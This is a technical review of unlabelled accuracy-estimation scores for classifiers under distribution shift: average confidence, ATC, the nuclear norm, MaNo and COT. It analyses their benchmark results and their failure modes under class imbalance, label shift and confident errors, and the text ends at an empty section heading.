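If a network were calibrated on the target, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, and theory could explain a good deal. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies this identity, from Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), to classifiers that screen traffic for safety. A second model estimates the probability that each verdict is right. The identity holds separately for each of the two possible verdicts, but only while those estimates are calibrated on current traffic. Labels from one period can show that the estimates are calibrated for that period, but after the traffic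 drifts, calibration is an assumption until someone refits the model with new labels.

Covariate shift alone can break calibration. Suppose that half of the source images with a confidence of 0.8 are easy ones that the network always gets right, and the other half are hard ones that it gets right 60% of the time. The group is calibrated, since 80% of its predictions are right. If the target contains only the hard images, confidence is still 0.8 but accuracy is 60%, even though no image's label has changed. To rule this out, confidence would have to be correct for each image, not only on average within a group. Garg and colleagues note that networks calibrated on the source are rarely calibrated on new domains.

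Recalibrating on unlabelled target data is circular as a way to estimate accuracy, because it requires an estimate of that accuracy first. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that sorts the target images into equal-sized groups by confidence and uses each group's accuracy to correct the confidences. Since there are no labels, it estimates each group's accuracy by multiplying the group's accuracy on the source by the ratio of overall target accuracy to source accuracy. The overall target accuracy has to come from a separate method for estimating accuracy without labels. This kind of calibration may therefore improve individual confidences, but it can't supply the overall accuracy.

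Li and colleagues fit separate correction parameters for each class on the source data, because networks trained on imbalanced data have a different confidence bias for rare classes than for common ones. This removes one known source of error but still assumes the biases are similar on the target.

Calibration on the target would also give the two norms a meaning, though a loose one. The square of the nuclear norm score never exceeds average confidence, so for a calibrated network it would be a lower limit on accuracy. Dividing the logits by 0.4 first, as Deng and colleagues did in 2023, gives up this guarantee, because it makes a calibrated network overconfident. For MaNo with softmax and $p = 4$, let $T = K^{1/4}S$, which rescales the maximum to 1. Then

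$$T^4 \le \mathrm{AC} \le T,$$

where the lower limit holds because the fourth powers in a row add up to no more than its largest entry. If $T$ is 0.9, a calibrated network has an accuracy between 66% and 90%.

Within those limits, both norms can rank test sets in the wrong order. For example, a calibrated network that favours neither class might be run on two large test sets with two classes. Its confidence is 0.8 on every image in the first set. In the second set, its confidence is 1 on half of the images and 0.5 on the rest.

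| Test set | Accuracy | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score | MaNo with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence always 0.8 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Half certain, half undecided | 75% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Both norms are higher for the second set, where accuracy is lower, because they give extra weight to very confident predictions. Average confidence can't misrank the two sets in this way if the network is calibrated. So average confidence, the simplest score, does better in the case where theory works best, and the norms can only have an advantage when calibration fails.

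### Which uncertainty should one average?

MaNo's exponent sets one of many possible ways to turn a row of probabilities into a measure of certainty. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues studied the choice of measure for ATC, which counts the images whose certainty exceeds a threshold, in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*. They proved that ATC's estimate depends only on how the measure ranks the rows. Two measures that rank all rows alike give the same accuracy estimate, because their fitted thresholds differ in value but fall at the same row.

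With two classes, nearly all the common measures, including the largest probability, negative entropy and the square root of the sum of squares, rank rows the same way because each increases with the larger probability. The sum of fourth powers in MaNo does too, so it would give the same ATC estimate. With three or more classes, the measures can disagree. The rows (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same largest probability, but their sums of squares are 0.38 and 0.5. Their sums of fourth powers, 0.07 and 0.125, differ by a larger ratio. If both rows came from a calibrated network, each prediction would be right half of the time, so these gaps would not reflect a difference in accuracy.

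The result doesn't apply to scores that average instead of counting. The table above has only two classes, so the largest probability and the sum of fourth powers rank individual rows identically, but their averages rank the two test sets in opposite orders because an average also depends on how large the differences between rows are. Theory therefore leaves even less room to choose the exponent for convenience in MaNo than it does in ATC, and it gives no reason to prefer 4.

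Maaz and colleagues also compared six measures within ATC in experiments. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to classify tweets by emotion, tweets by emoji and bank customers' questions by topic, with up to 77 classes. They found that the measures estimated accuracy about equally well, and recommended the largest probability. They used each dataset's ordinary test split, so the comparison doesn't show which measure holds up best under a distribution shift.

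## On which benchmark shifts do the scores follow accuracy?

Theory gives no general reason to prefer one score, so the case for each relies on experiments. The results depend heavily on the kind of distribution shift. Several scores follow accuracy almost perfectly when a program has corrupted the test images. When the images come in a different style or from a different experimental batch, the correlations are mostly lower and are computed from far fewer test sets.

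### Corrupted images

In 2023 Deng and colleagues tested the nuclear norm on three benchmarks. Each has 95 test sets, made by applying the same 19 corruptions at five severities to one collection of images. ImageNet-C uses ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and CIFAR-10-C uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They made the third, CUB-200-C, themselves from photographs of 200 bird species, many of which look alike. They ran six networks on ImageNet-C and three on each of the other two. The table gives the average R² over the networks.

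| Benchmark | Average confidence | Negative entropy | DoC | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.920 | 0.990 |
| CUB-200-C | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.989 |

The nuclear norm's lead varies by network. Among the transformers, BEiT shows almost no difference, with an R² of 0.988 for the nuclear norm and 0.985 for ATC, while Swin shows a larger one, 0.949 against 0.815. The largest gap is for a ResNet-101 on the birds, where average confidence has an R² of 0.303, ATC 0.351 and the nuclear norm 0.987. The nuclear norm therefore helps most with networks whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

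On CIFAR-10-C, the nuclear norm has a higher R² than ATC mostly because ATC's points lie along a curve. Both scores put the test sets in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.995 for the nuclear norm and 0.991 for ATC, so either works for finding which test sets are hardest. On the bird data, ATC also ranks the test sets less accurately, with a ρ of 0.908 compared with 0.997 for the nuclear norm.

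Deng and colleagues also compared the nuclear norm with ProjNorm and ALine-D, which both need more than a single run of one network. ProjNorm fine-tunes the network on each test set, with the network's own predictions as labels, and ALine-D measures how often several networks agree. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10-C, the R² was 0.973 for ProjNorm, 0.974 for ALine-D and 0.990 for the nuclear norm.

The 95 test sets in a benchmark of this kind are less varied than their number suggests, because they all show the same images and each corruption accounts for five sets that differ only in severity. Deng and colleagues therefore made 200 more test sets from CIFAR-10. Each combined three corruptions at random strengths, chosen at random from ten that look unlike the original 19. For all four methods tested (average confidence, ATC, DoC and the nuclear norm), these sets fell around the line fitted on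 CIFAR-10-C. The nuclear norm gave better estimates than the other methods on the sets where the classifier's accuracy was lowest.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2024 with MaNo and COT included. They added CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes and again 95 test sets, and TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes and 75 test sets. Their three networks were all residual networks: ResNet18, ResNet50 and the wider WRN-50-2. These are the average R² values:

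| Benchmark | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 0.727 | 0.693 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

MaNo, COT and the nuclear norm nearly tie. MaNo leads clearly only on CIFAR-100-C, COT is slightly ahead on TinyImageNet-C, and the two are level on ImageNet-C. Even average confidence reaches 0.981 on ImageNet-C, which leaves little room for the more elaborate scores to do better with these networks. The gap between the simple and elaborate scores is wider on TinyImageNet-C, but the simple scores' figures there look doubtful. ResNet18 and ResNet50 have identical values for average confidence (0.670) and ATC (0.751), and identical rank correlations, which is very unlikely for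 two different networks.

The nuclear norm isn't the best predictor of accuracy on every kind of corruption. In their 2025 benchmark, Deng and colleagues added ImageNet-3D, which uses the depth of each scene to make corruptions more realistic, for example by making fog thicker around distant objects. It has six corruptions at five severities, or 30 test sets. ATC had a higher R² than the nuclear norm for all five networks, with an average of 0.985 against 0.975.

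### Unfamiliar kinds within familiar classes

For subpopulation shift, Xie and colleagues used four versions of BREEDS. The network trains on some of the original ImageNet classes within each broad class and is tested on others. For example, it might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on different breeds. The number in each version's name is the number of broad classes.

| Benchmark | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
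|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 0.817 | 0.847 | 0.985 | 0.947 | 0.993 |
| Entity-30 | 0.781 | 0.823 | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
| Living-17 | 0.907 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.972 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.849 | 0.897 | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.977 |

MaNo has the highest average each time, by about 0.01. But these results resemble those for corruption because Xie and colleagues built the test sets from ImageNet-C, and each point in their plot for Entity-13 is one type of corruption at one severity. The unfamiliar subclasses seem to be present in all the test sets, so the points differ in their corruption. Any loss of accuracy from the new subclasses alone is then common to all the points, and the fitted line already accounts for it.

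High correlations here show that the scores still follow corruption severity when the subclasses are unfamiliar. They don't show whether a score would reflect the drop in accuracy from familiar breeds to unfamiliar ones in clean photographs.

### Changes of style and experimental batch

Xie and colleagues' evidence for natural shift comes from four benchmarks, whose sizes Yu and colleagues list:

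- PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- Office-Home has 15,588 images of everyday objects in 65 classes, as artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- DomainNet has about 587,000 images in 345 classes and six styles.
- RxRx1 has microscope images of cells that received one of 1,139 genetic treatments, and the network must identify the treatment. The shift comes from differences between batches of the experiment.

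Xie and colleagues tested the same three residual networks on the styles or batches left out of training, with these average R² values:

| Benchmark | Likely test sets per architecture | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 12 | 0.437 | 0.486 | 0.609 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| Office-Home | 12 | 0.768 | 0.480 | 0.730 | 0.781 | 0.854 |
| DomainNet | 30 | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.805 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
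| RxRx1 | 3 | 0.937 | 0.779 | 0.877 | 0.953 | 0.977 |

MaNo comes first on all four benchmarks, with COT close behind on DomainNet, PACS and RxRx1. The nuclear norm was nearly perfect on corrupted images, but it is far behind on PACS and does worse than average confidence on Office-Home and RxRx1. Much of MaNo's advantage on PACS comes from its normalisation, softrun, since the nuclear norm also does well there when it uses softrun.

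The counts in the second column are inferences, but two of them can be checked against the rank correlations. With twelve test sets and no ties, Spearman's ρ must be 1 minus a multiple of 1/143. All 18 reported values for the nuclear norm, COT and MaNo on PACS and Office-Home fit this pattern. An arbitrary three-decimal number would fit only about one time in seven, so twelve is almost certainly right. For RxRx1, every reported ρ is 0.5 or 1, which is consistent with three test sets. The count for DomainNet is less certain. Training on each of six styles and testing on the other five would give 30 pairs, but the possible values of ρ would then be too close together to check.

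Three test sets are too few to compare methods, so all the differences on RxRx1 could be due to chance. If a score and the accuracy were unrelated, normally distributed random numbers, R² would still exceed 0.9 about one time in five.

Twelve points are better but still leave wide margins. If the points were independent, the nuclear norm's observed R² of 0.61 on PACS would be compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.87. MaNo's lead on PACS is more convincing because it recurs with all three architectures. MaNo's R² values are 0.827, 0.923 and 0.924, while the nuclear norm's are 0.609, 0.611 and 0.607. However, the three comparisons use the same images, so they are not separate confirmations.

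If the twelve PACS test sets come from training on each of the four styles in turn, the points on the graph come from four networks rather than one. A score could then follow accuracy well for each network and still have a low R² over all four together, because the networks differ in how overconfident they are. This may partly explain why average confidence has an R² of only 0.070 for ResNet50 on PACS.

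On Office-Home the ranking is less certain than the averages suggest. COT's values for the three networks are 0.863, 0.762 and 0.863, which average 0.829, not the printed 0.781. The two networks with 0.863 also have the same rank correlation, so one of these entries is probably a copying error. If so, MaNo's true lead over COT is between 0.025 and 0.073.

Rotation prediction, an older method, also does well on Office-Home, where its R² is higher than MaNo's for both ResNet50 and WRN-50-2. It gives the network the extra task of predicting how far an image has been rotated, using automatically generated labels, and takes the accuracy on that task as the score. But the method requires special training, and its R² falls to 0.588 on DomainNet.

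### Natural test sets and a line fitted on corruptions

Deng and colleagues instead fitted a line to a network's scores and accuracies on corrupted test sets, then checked whether natural test sets fell near it. This is closer to how someone would use a score in practice, because anyone with labelled source images can corrupt them and fit the line, while a dozen labelled natural test sets are hard to find.

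For ImageNet they used six natural sets. Three are versions of the set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, with 10,000 images each. The others are ImageNet-S, with about 51,000 sketches; ImageNet-R, with 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 of the classes; and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. For CIFAR-10 they used two small sets collected by repeating the original procedure, and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs. For the birds they used a set of paintings.

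The natural sets lay close to the line for most networks with the nuclear norm, but ImageNet-S and ObjectNet lay far from it with the other methods. Average confidence and ATC often underestimated accuracy on the harder CIFAR-10 and bird sets. The appendix is less favourable than the main text about ObjectNet, which it describes as always off the line. In 2025 Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison for DenseNet with twelve scores, and the nuclear norm again followed accuracy most closely.

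This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers ten natural test sets, three of them from one project, and neither paper computes a correlation for these sets, so readers have to judge the distances by eye. The nuclear norm's low R² on PACS doesn't contradict this evidence, because the PACS networks were trained on a few thousand images in one style, while the ImageNet networks were trained on more than a million varied photographs.

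Xie and colleagues ran one comparable test of MaNo. They fitted a line relating score to accuracy on ImageNet-C for a ResNet18, then applied it to Recht and colleagues' photographs with the ten unfamiliar corruptions added. MaNo stayed on the line, the nuclear norm deviated somewhat, and average confidence followed a separate trend for each collection. Because all these test sets are corrupted, the result is only partly about natural shift.

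Deng and colleagues keep only the logits of the classes that a natural set such as ImageNet-R shares with ImageNet. This complicates checking MaNo on such sets, because its highest possible value is 0.178 with 1,000 classes but 0.266 with 200. Reducing the number of classes can therefore move a test set away from the line for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The nuclear norm's highest possible value is 1 in both cases.

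### The 2025 benchmark reverses the ranking

The 2025 benchmark by Deng and colleagues compares twelve scores, including MaNo and COT. It tests three networks on CIFAR-10-C, three on CUB-200-C and five on each ImageNet benchmark. Two of the five are versions of CLIP, a model that uses the class names to classify images, without training on ImageNet's labels. The last row of the table is the mean of the four rows above it.

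| Benchmark | Test sets | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 95 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.892 |
| CUB-200-C | 95 | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.989 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| ImageNet-C | 95 | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-3D | 30 | 0.956 | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.934 |
| Mean | | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.882 |

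The nuclear norm is now well ahead of MaNo, which does about as well as average confidence. Even CTD, which ignores confidence altogether, has a higher mean than MaNo, at 0.935. (The paper's own summary row differs from these means for some scores. It gives 0.891 for ATC, and 0.914 for class entropy, whose results for the individual networks imply about 0.83.)

Two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, also appear in the 2024 comparison. Between that comparison and this one, MaNo's R² fell from 0.996 to 0.892 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.993 to 0.814 on ImageNet-C. The nuclear norm's R² changed little, from 0.995 to 0.992 and from 0.988 to 0.981. Weijian Deng is an author of the MaNo paper and of both papers on the nuclear norm, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the difference.

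MaNo's largest lead in 2024 was on natural shift, for which the 2025 benchmark reports no fixed-network R². This accounts for part of the difference between the papers' overall conclusions, but it can't explain why MaNo does worse on CIFAR-10-C, where both papers use the same kinds of corrupted images.

On ImageNet-C, MaNo's R² is only 0.391 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Leaving ConvNeXt out of the ImageNet-C average would raise MaNo's overall mean to 0.909, still below the nuclear norm's 0.985.

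**Networks and training.** Xie and colleagues trained three closely related networks, all with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on the other datasets. Deng and colleagues used more varied networks, and for ImageNet they took public models that other groups had trained in different ways.

On ImageNet-C, every score that depends only on confidence does badly with ConvNeXt. Average confidence has an R² of 0.543, ATC 0.409 and negative entropy 0.355, while the nuclear norm has 0.967, COT 0.957 and CTD 0.918. The problem is therefore in the network's confidence rather than anything specific to MaNo. ConvNeXt's training used label smoothing, which penalises near-certain predictions and may have weakened the link between the network's confidence and its accuracy. But MaNo has an R² of 0.936 with the same network on ImageNet-3D, so the training recipe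 can't be the whole explanation.

Deng and colleagues apply a probit transformation to both axes. It stretches values near 1, so it spreads out high accuracies and high nuclear norm scores. It doesn't spread out high MaNo scores this way, because MaNo never comes near 1.

Suppose MaNo were exactly proportional to accuracy on five test sets with accuracies of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, and reached its maximum at 100%. Its R² would be 1 on the original axes, but after the transformation it would be about 0.96 with ten classes and 0.93 with 1,000. A score equal to the accuracy would keep an R² of 1. The transformation thus puts MaNo at a small disadvantage. It didn't prevent MaNo from reaching 0.981 for DenseNet on ImageNet-C, and it can't account for an R² of 0.391.

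**Softmax temperature.** Deng and colleagues (2023) divided the logits by a softmax temperature of 0.4 for all their results. The 2025 paper gives no temperature for its softmax probabilities. Both papers cover the same nine pairs of network and corruption benchmark. The nuclear norm's R² is identical to three decimals in eight of the nine pairs, but that of average confidence agrees in only one. Some of the differences are large. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, average confidence falls from 0.894 in the 2023 paper to 0.543 in the 2025 paper, and ATC falls from 0.888 to 0.409.

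The nuclear norm's values probably still come from sharpened probabilities, and those for the confidence scores from ordinary ones, because a change of temperature would almost certainly have altered the nuclear norm's third decimal in more than one case. If so, the 2025 table overstates the nuclear norm's lead. With the same temperature for both, the R² for ConvNeXt was 0.967 for the nuclear norm and 0.894 for average confidence, a real advantage but a far smaller one than the table shows. MaNo might also have gained from sharper logits.

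The 2024 comparison may have had the opposite bias. MaNo used its own normalisation, with a threshold that suits the benchmarks, while the nuclear norm used softmax, apparently without the temperature its designers recommend.

**The switch between formulas.** With 1,000 classes, the formula in the 2024 paper always selects softmax, but the 2025 benchmark can select the quadratic because it leaves $\log K$ out of MaNo's statistic. For example, a network that exactly reproduces smoothed labels might give one class a probability of 0.9001 and each of the other 999 a probability of 0.0001. The benchmark's statistic, the average divergence from uniform predictions, is then about 2.3, which is below the threshold of 5, so MaNo would use the quadratic. Adding $\log K$ raises the statistic to 9.2, and MaNo would use softmax. The 2025 benchmark may therefore have normalised some networks' outputs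 differently from the method in the 2024 paper. This could have lowered MaNo's results, although average confidence, which doesn't involve the switch, also did badly for ConvNeXt.

### MaNo with newer architectures

The best evidence that the choice of network matters comes from an appendix to the MaNo paper. Xie and colleagues repeated six of their benchmarks (CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, PACS, Office-Home, Entity-13 and Entity-30) with a vision transformer (ViT) and a ConvNeXt. The table compares the mean R² over these six benchmarks with the mean for the residual networks.

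| Network | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks (average of three) | 0.776 | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.953 |
| ViT | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.918 | 0.867 | 0.882 | 0.895 |

MaNo does far better than average confidence with the residual networks. With ViT its lead is under 0.01, and with ConvNeXt average confidence does better on all six benchmarks. Across the two newer networks, average confidence has a mean of 0.918 and MaNo 0.910, although Xie and colleagues describe MaNo as the best method overall. The mean for average confidence is about 0.14 higher with the newer networks than with the residual networks, and the increases for negative entropy and ATC are almost as large. The mean for the nuclear norm hardly changes, and those for COT and MaNo are lower.

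On PACS, the nuclear norm trailed MaNo by 0.28 with the residual networks, but it leads with the newer networks, 0.829 to 0.789. With ConvNeXt it also leads on CIFAR-10-C, 0.991 to 0.916, the same order as in the 2025 benchmark, but its R² on Office-Home is only 0.514. COT's low value on Office-Home, 0.642, is suspect because ViT and ConvNeXt have the same value and the same rank correlation.

The two papers agree more than one would expect from their averages. On corrupted images, the nuclear norm and COT have a high R² with nearly every network, while MaNo does very well with residual networks but unevenly with others. On changes of style, MaNo leads with residual networks on a few test sets, and no score leads consistently with newer networks.

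These results agree with the contrast between synthetic and natural shift that Yu and colleagues, who belong to neither group, found with 1,444 trained networks. Their benchmark includes the nuclear norm, MaNo and COT, but it can't establish the order of the scores for a fixed network, because many of its natural datasets have only one test set and so allow correlations only across networks. It does cover shifts missing from both fixed-network comparisons, including wildlife cameras in new locations, satellite images from later years and other regions, objects against unusual backgrounds, and groups of people who were rare in the training data.

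## When do the scores give the wrong answer?

### Unequal classes

The nuclear norm score can rank classifiers wrongly when the classes are imbalanced. Suppose a test set contains 90 healthy patients and 10 ill ones, and a classifier labels every patient correctly with full certainty. The square roots of its predicted class counts add up to 12.65, and dividing by √200 gives a score of 0.894. A second classifier, just as certain, labels 40 of the healthy patients ill and the rest of the patients correctly. Its accuracy is only 60%, but it scores 1 because its predictions are split evenly between the classes. A third, also fully certain, labels everyone healthy, which gives it 90% accuracy and a score of 0.707. Average confidence and MaNo give all three classifiers the same value, because every prediction is certain.

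In 2023 Deng and colleagues tested how much class imbalance the score can tolerate. They made long-tailed versions of ImageNet-C, in which class sizes fall exponentially and the ratio of the smallest class to the largest ranges from 0.8 to 0.1. They fitted a line to ViT's results on balanced sets, then checked whether results on the long-tailed sets, which used 19 corruptions at the second of five severities, stayed near that line. For the nuclear norm and information maximisation (IM), the results stayed near the line at ratios of 0.4 or more but not at 0.2 or less. ATC was more stable under strong imbalance.

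In 2025 Deng and colleagues repeated the test with eight scores. Average confidence and DoC followed accuracy at every ratio. The nuclear norm, IM, COT and SoftmaxCorr again became unreliable at ratios of 0.2 or less, while class entropy and CTD did badly throughout. Both papers plot these results but give no error values. The test did not include MaNo, which should behave more like average confidence because it has no term for the spread of predictions.

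The nuclear norm's tolerance of mild imbalance follows from its formula. The table gives the values for a perfect, fully certain classifier on 1,000 classes whose sizes decline exponentially. On a balanced set, the nuclear norm score would be 1 and CTD would be 0.

| Smallest class ÷ largest class | Nuclear norm score | CTD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.997 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.991 | 0.11 |
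| 0.2 | 0.974 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.27 |

The sum of square roots is almost flat around equal class counts, so small departures lower it very little. The score reaches its maximum only when the classes are equal, so the 2025 paper can't be right to attribute the nuclear norm's resilience to making no assumption about class proportions. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the score implicitly assumes no strong label shift.

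CTD responds to imbalance much sooner, but at a ratio of 0.8 the effect is still too small to explain its poor results. The choice of test sets is probably part of the cause. Even on all 95 balanced ImageNet-C sets, ViT's R² was only 0.868 for CTD and 0.885 for class entropy, compared with 0.991 for the nuclear norm. The long-tailed test uses a single severity, which narrows the range of accuracies and makes a noisy score look worse.

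SoftmaxCorr's failure is harder to interpret. The 2025 paper defines the score with a reference distribution taken from a vision-language model's predictions on the same test images, so the reference should adjust when the class proportions change. But the paper's discussion of imbalance describes the reference as fixed. If the experiment used a fixed uniform reference, it didn't test the feature meant to handle imbalance.

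### Correcting for imbalance

The 2023 paper proposes a correction for imbalance, the rectified nuclear norm. It leaves the sum of singular values alone and changes the divisor from $\sqrt{\min(n,K)\cdot n}$ to $\sqrt{\min(n,K_{\text{head}})\cdot n}$, where

$$K_{\text{head}} = K-80\,(1-r_m)$$

and $r_m$ is the estimated size of the ten rarest classes divided by that of the ten commonest. The idea is to stop expecting predictions to spread fully into the rare classes. Deng and colleagues chose the constant 80 by experiment for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With ten classes and a ratio of 0.1, the formula would give a negative number of classes.

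They report that the correction improved the results for ViT on imbalanced ImageNet-C, but again show this only in a plot, and they call the correction a starting point. The formula gives a rough estimate of its effect. At a ratio of 0.1, $K_{\text{head}}$ is about 928 and every score rises by 3.8%, which raises the perfect classifier's score from 0.950 to 0.986. At a ratio of 0.4, the correction is too strong and raises the same classifier's score from 0.991 to 1.016, above the intended maximum of 1.

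A new divisor also can't change the order of two classifiers on the same test set. In the example with 100 patients, the classifier with 60% accuracy would still score higher than the perfect one. The version of IM that accepts known class proportions ranks the three classifiers in that example in order of accuracy. With proportions of 90% and 10%, it gives 0.69 to the perfect classifier, 0.59 to the one that calls everyone healthy and 0.18 to the one with the even split.

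Both corrections need the class proportions of an unlabelled test set. Deng and colleagues estimate them with black-box shift estimation, which Zachary Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018. The method uses labelled source data to measure how often the classifier assigns images of each true class to each predicted class. It then looks for the class proportions that would produce the classifier's predictions on the test set. The corrected nuclear norm therefore needs source labels, which the original didn't.

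For example, a classifier labels 90% of the cats and 20% of the dogs in the source data as cats. On the target, it labels 69% of the images as cats. If $x$ is the true share of cats in the target, then $0.9x+0.2(1-x)=0.69$, so $x$ is 70%, and the classifier's accuracy is 87%.

The calculation assumes label shift, meaning that cats and dogs look the same as before. Suppose instead that half the target images show cats, but blur makes the classifier label 98% of cats and 40% of dogs as cats. It again labels 69% of the images as cats, so the method still estimates that 70% are cats. The true accuracy is now 79%. The correction would treat the uneven predictions as class imbalance, although they come from errors. Predicted class frequencies alone don't show whether the classes have changed or the classifier has begun to favour one of them.

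### Radar detectors and drifting predictions

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to assume that the class proportions haven't changed and to count any drift in the predictions as error. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests such a method on a network for distinguishing the radar echoes of ships and buoys from those of waves. The method, called POT, uses the same formula as COT, with the labels taken from source data. Its thresholded version, TPOT, corresponds to COTT.

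The data come from a coastal radar at Yantai, China, which recorded 65.5 seconds of echoes every hour over several days in November 2022, in light to rough seas. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one of the 71 recordings, and tested each detector on the other 70. Each method therefore estimated 560 error rates. The table shows the average difference between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

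| Classes | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 31.45 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 35.11 | 31.82 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

These averages give equal weight to each band of true error rates, so the few recordings on which a detector failed badly count as much as the many on which it did well. A plain average would probably make the confidence scores look better. But an operator most needs to find the detectors that fail badly, and average confidence, DoC and ATC underestimated the error most in those cases.

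Zang and colleagues also plotted the estimation errors against the distance between the predicted and true class shares. The error of average confidence generally grew with this distance, while POT's error showed no similar rise and mostly stayed below ten percentage points. This is good evidence that changes in predicted class frequencies can reveal failures that average confidence misses, at least when the true proportions stay the same.

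The number of ships near a coast varies in practice, which makes POT overestimate the error, as COT does. If a detector were trained on data in which half the examples were targets, and then perfectly classified a recording in which only 10% were, POT would estimate its error at 40%. Zang and colleagues state the assumption and acknowledge that their method can't detect systematic swaps between classes that leave the totals unchanged. They didn't test the nuclear norm or MaNo.

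### Two causes at once

Even a correct assumption about one cause of a shift can mislead if there is a second cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. Listening activity in the data may be low because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also be low because a fault in the data pipeline fails to match users to their activity and records zeros, even though the users haven't changed.

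They compared two ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels against a baseline that assumed performance hadn't changed. Importance weighting gives more weight to old, labelled users who resemble the current ones, and assumes that users with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport, which is a different method from COT, pairs each current user with an old one by matching their input features, then gives the current user the old user's label. It assumes that the recorded features changed but the outcomes did not.

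The table gives the mean absolute error of the F1 estimates over 30 random draws. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who do leave with the share of actual leavers the model identifies.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the users' activity recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
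| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes but does worse than the baseline for the other. When both causes are present, both methods do worse than the baseline. The baseline's error is smallest in this case, probably because the two causes shift the F1 score in opposite directions and their effects partly cancel.

The experiment doesn't include any score based on the output matrix, but those scores can't separate the two causes either, because identical inputs give identical scores, as in the earlier X-ray example.

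Leest and colleagues propose recording which parts of the pipeline have failed and reproducing those failures on old labelled data, while also adjusting for changes in the population. In their tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating pipeline failures from population changes generally improved the estimates. Nuclear norm users could apply the same idea by adding a known fault to the labelled test sets before fitting the line that predicts accuracy from the score.

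### Confident mistakes

ImageNet networks often misclassify ObjectNet's household objects with high confidence. The 2023 paper's main text says ObjectNet lies very close to the nuclear norm's fitted line, but its appendix says ObjectNet is "always off the linear line" because of these confident errors.

Both statements could be true if ObjectNet is nearer to the nuclear norm's line than to the others but consistently on the side where the score is too high for the network's accuracy. The line then overestimates accuracy, but the paper doesn't give the distance, so readers can't tell by how many points. Class imbalance can have the opposite effect, as with the perfect classifier that scored 0.894. ObjectNet's classes are also unequal in size, so the two errors may partly cancel out, and a point near the line doesn't prove that either error is small.

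Xie and colleagues accept that no normalisation can correct this kind of failure. They advise users to make sure that the method's assumptions hold, and expect them to hold for well-calibrated models trained on diverse data. But a user can't confirm calibration on the target without labels. Diversity in the training data is easier to check, but it only makes confident errors less likely. Networks trained on ImageNet's varied photographs still make confident mistakes on ObjectNet.

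Test-time adaptation, the adaptation to unlabelled target images that Xie and colleagues warn about, can produce such a network. One well-known method, Tent, adjusts some of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions. In an extreme case, it could do this by doubling every logit. For two classes with logits 1 and 0, the confidence would rise from 0.73 to 0.88, but the predicted class would stay the same. If such predictions divide evenly between the classes, the nuclear norm score also rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and MaNo with softmax from 0.62 to 0.74, although the accuracy doesn't change.

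Adaptation in practice often improves accuracy, so part of a rise in the score may reflect a real gain. A line fitted to the original network doesn't show which part. One could refit the line by adapting the network separately to each labelled test set, so that the points on the graph have gone through the same process as the new data. Xie and colleagues base their warning on reasoning and don't test adapted networks.

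### Small test sets

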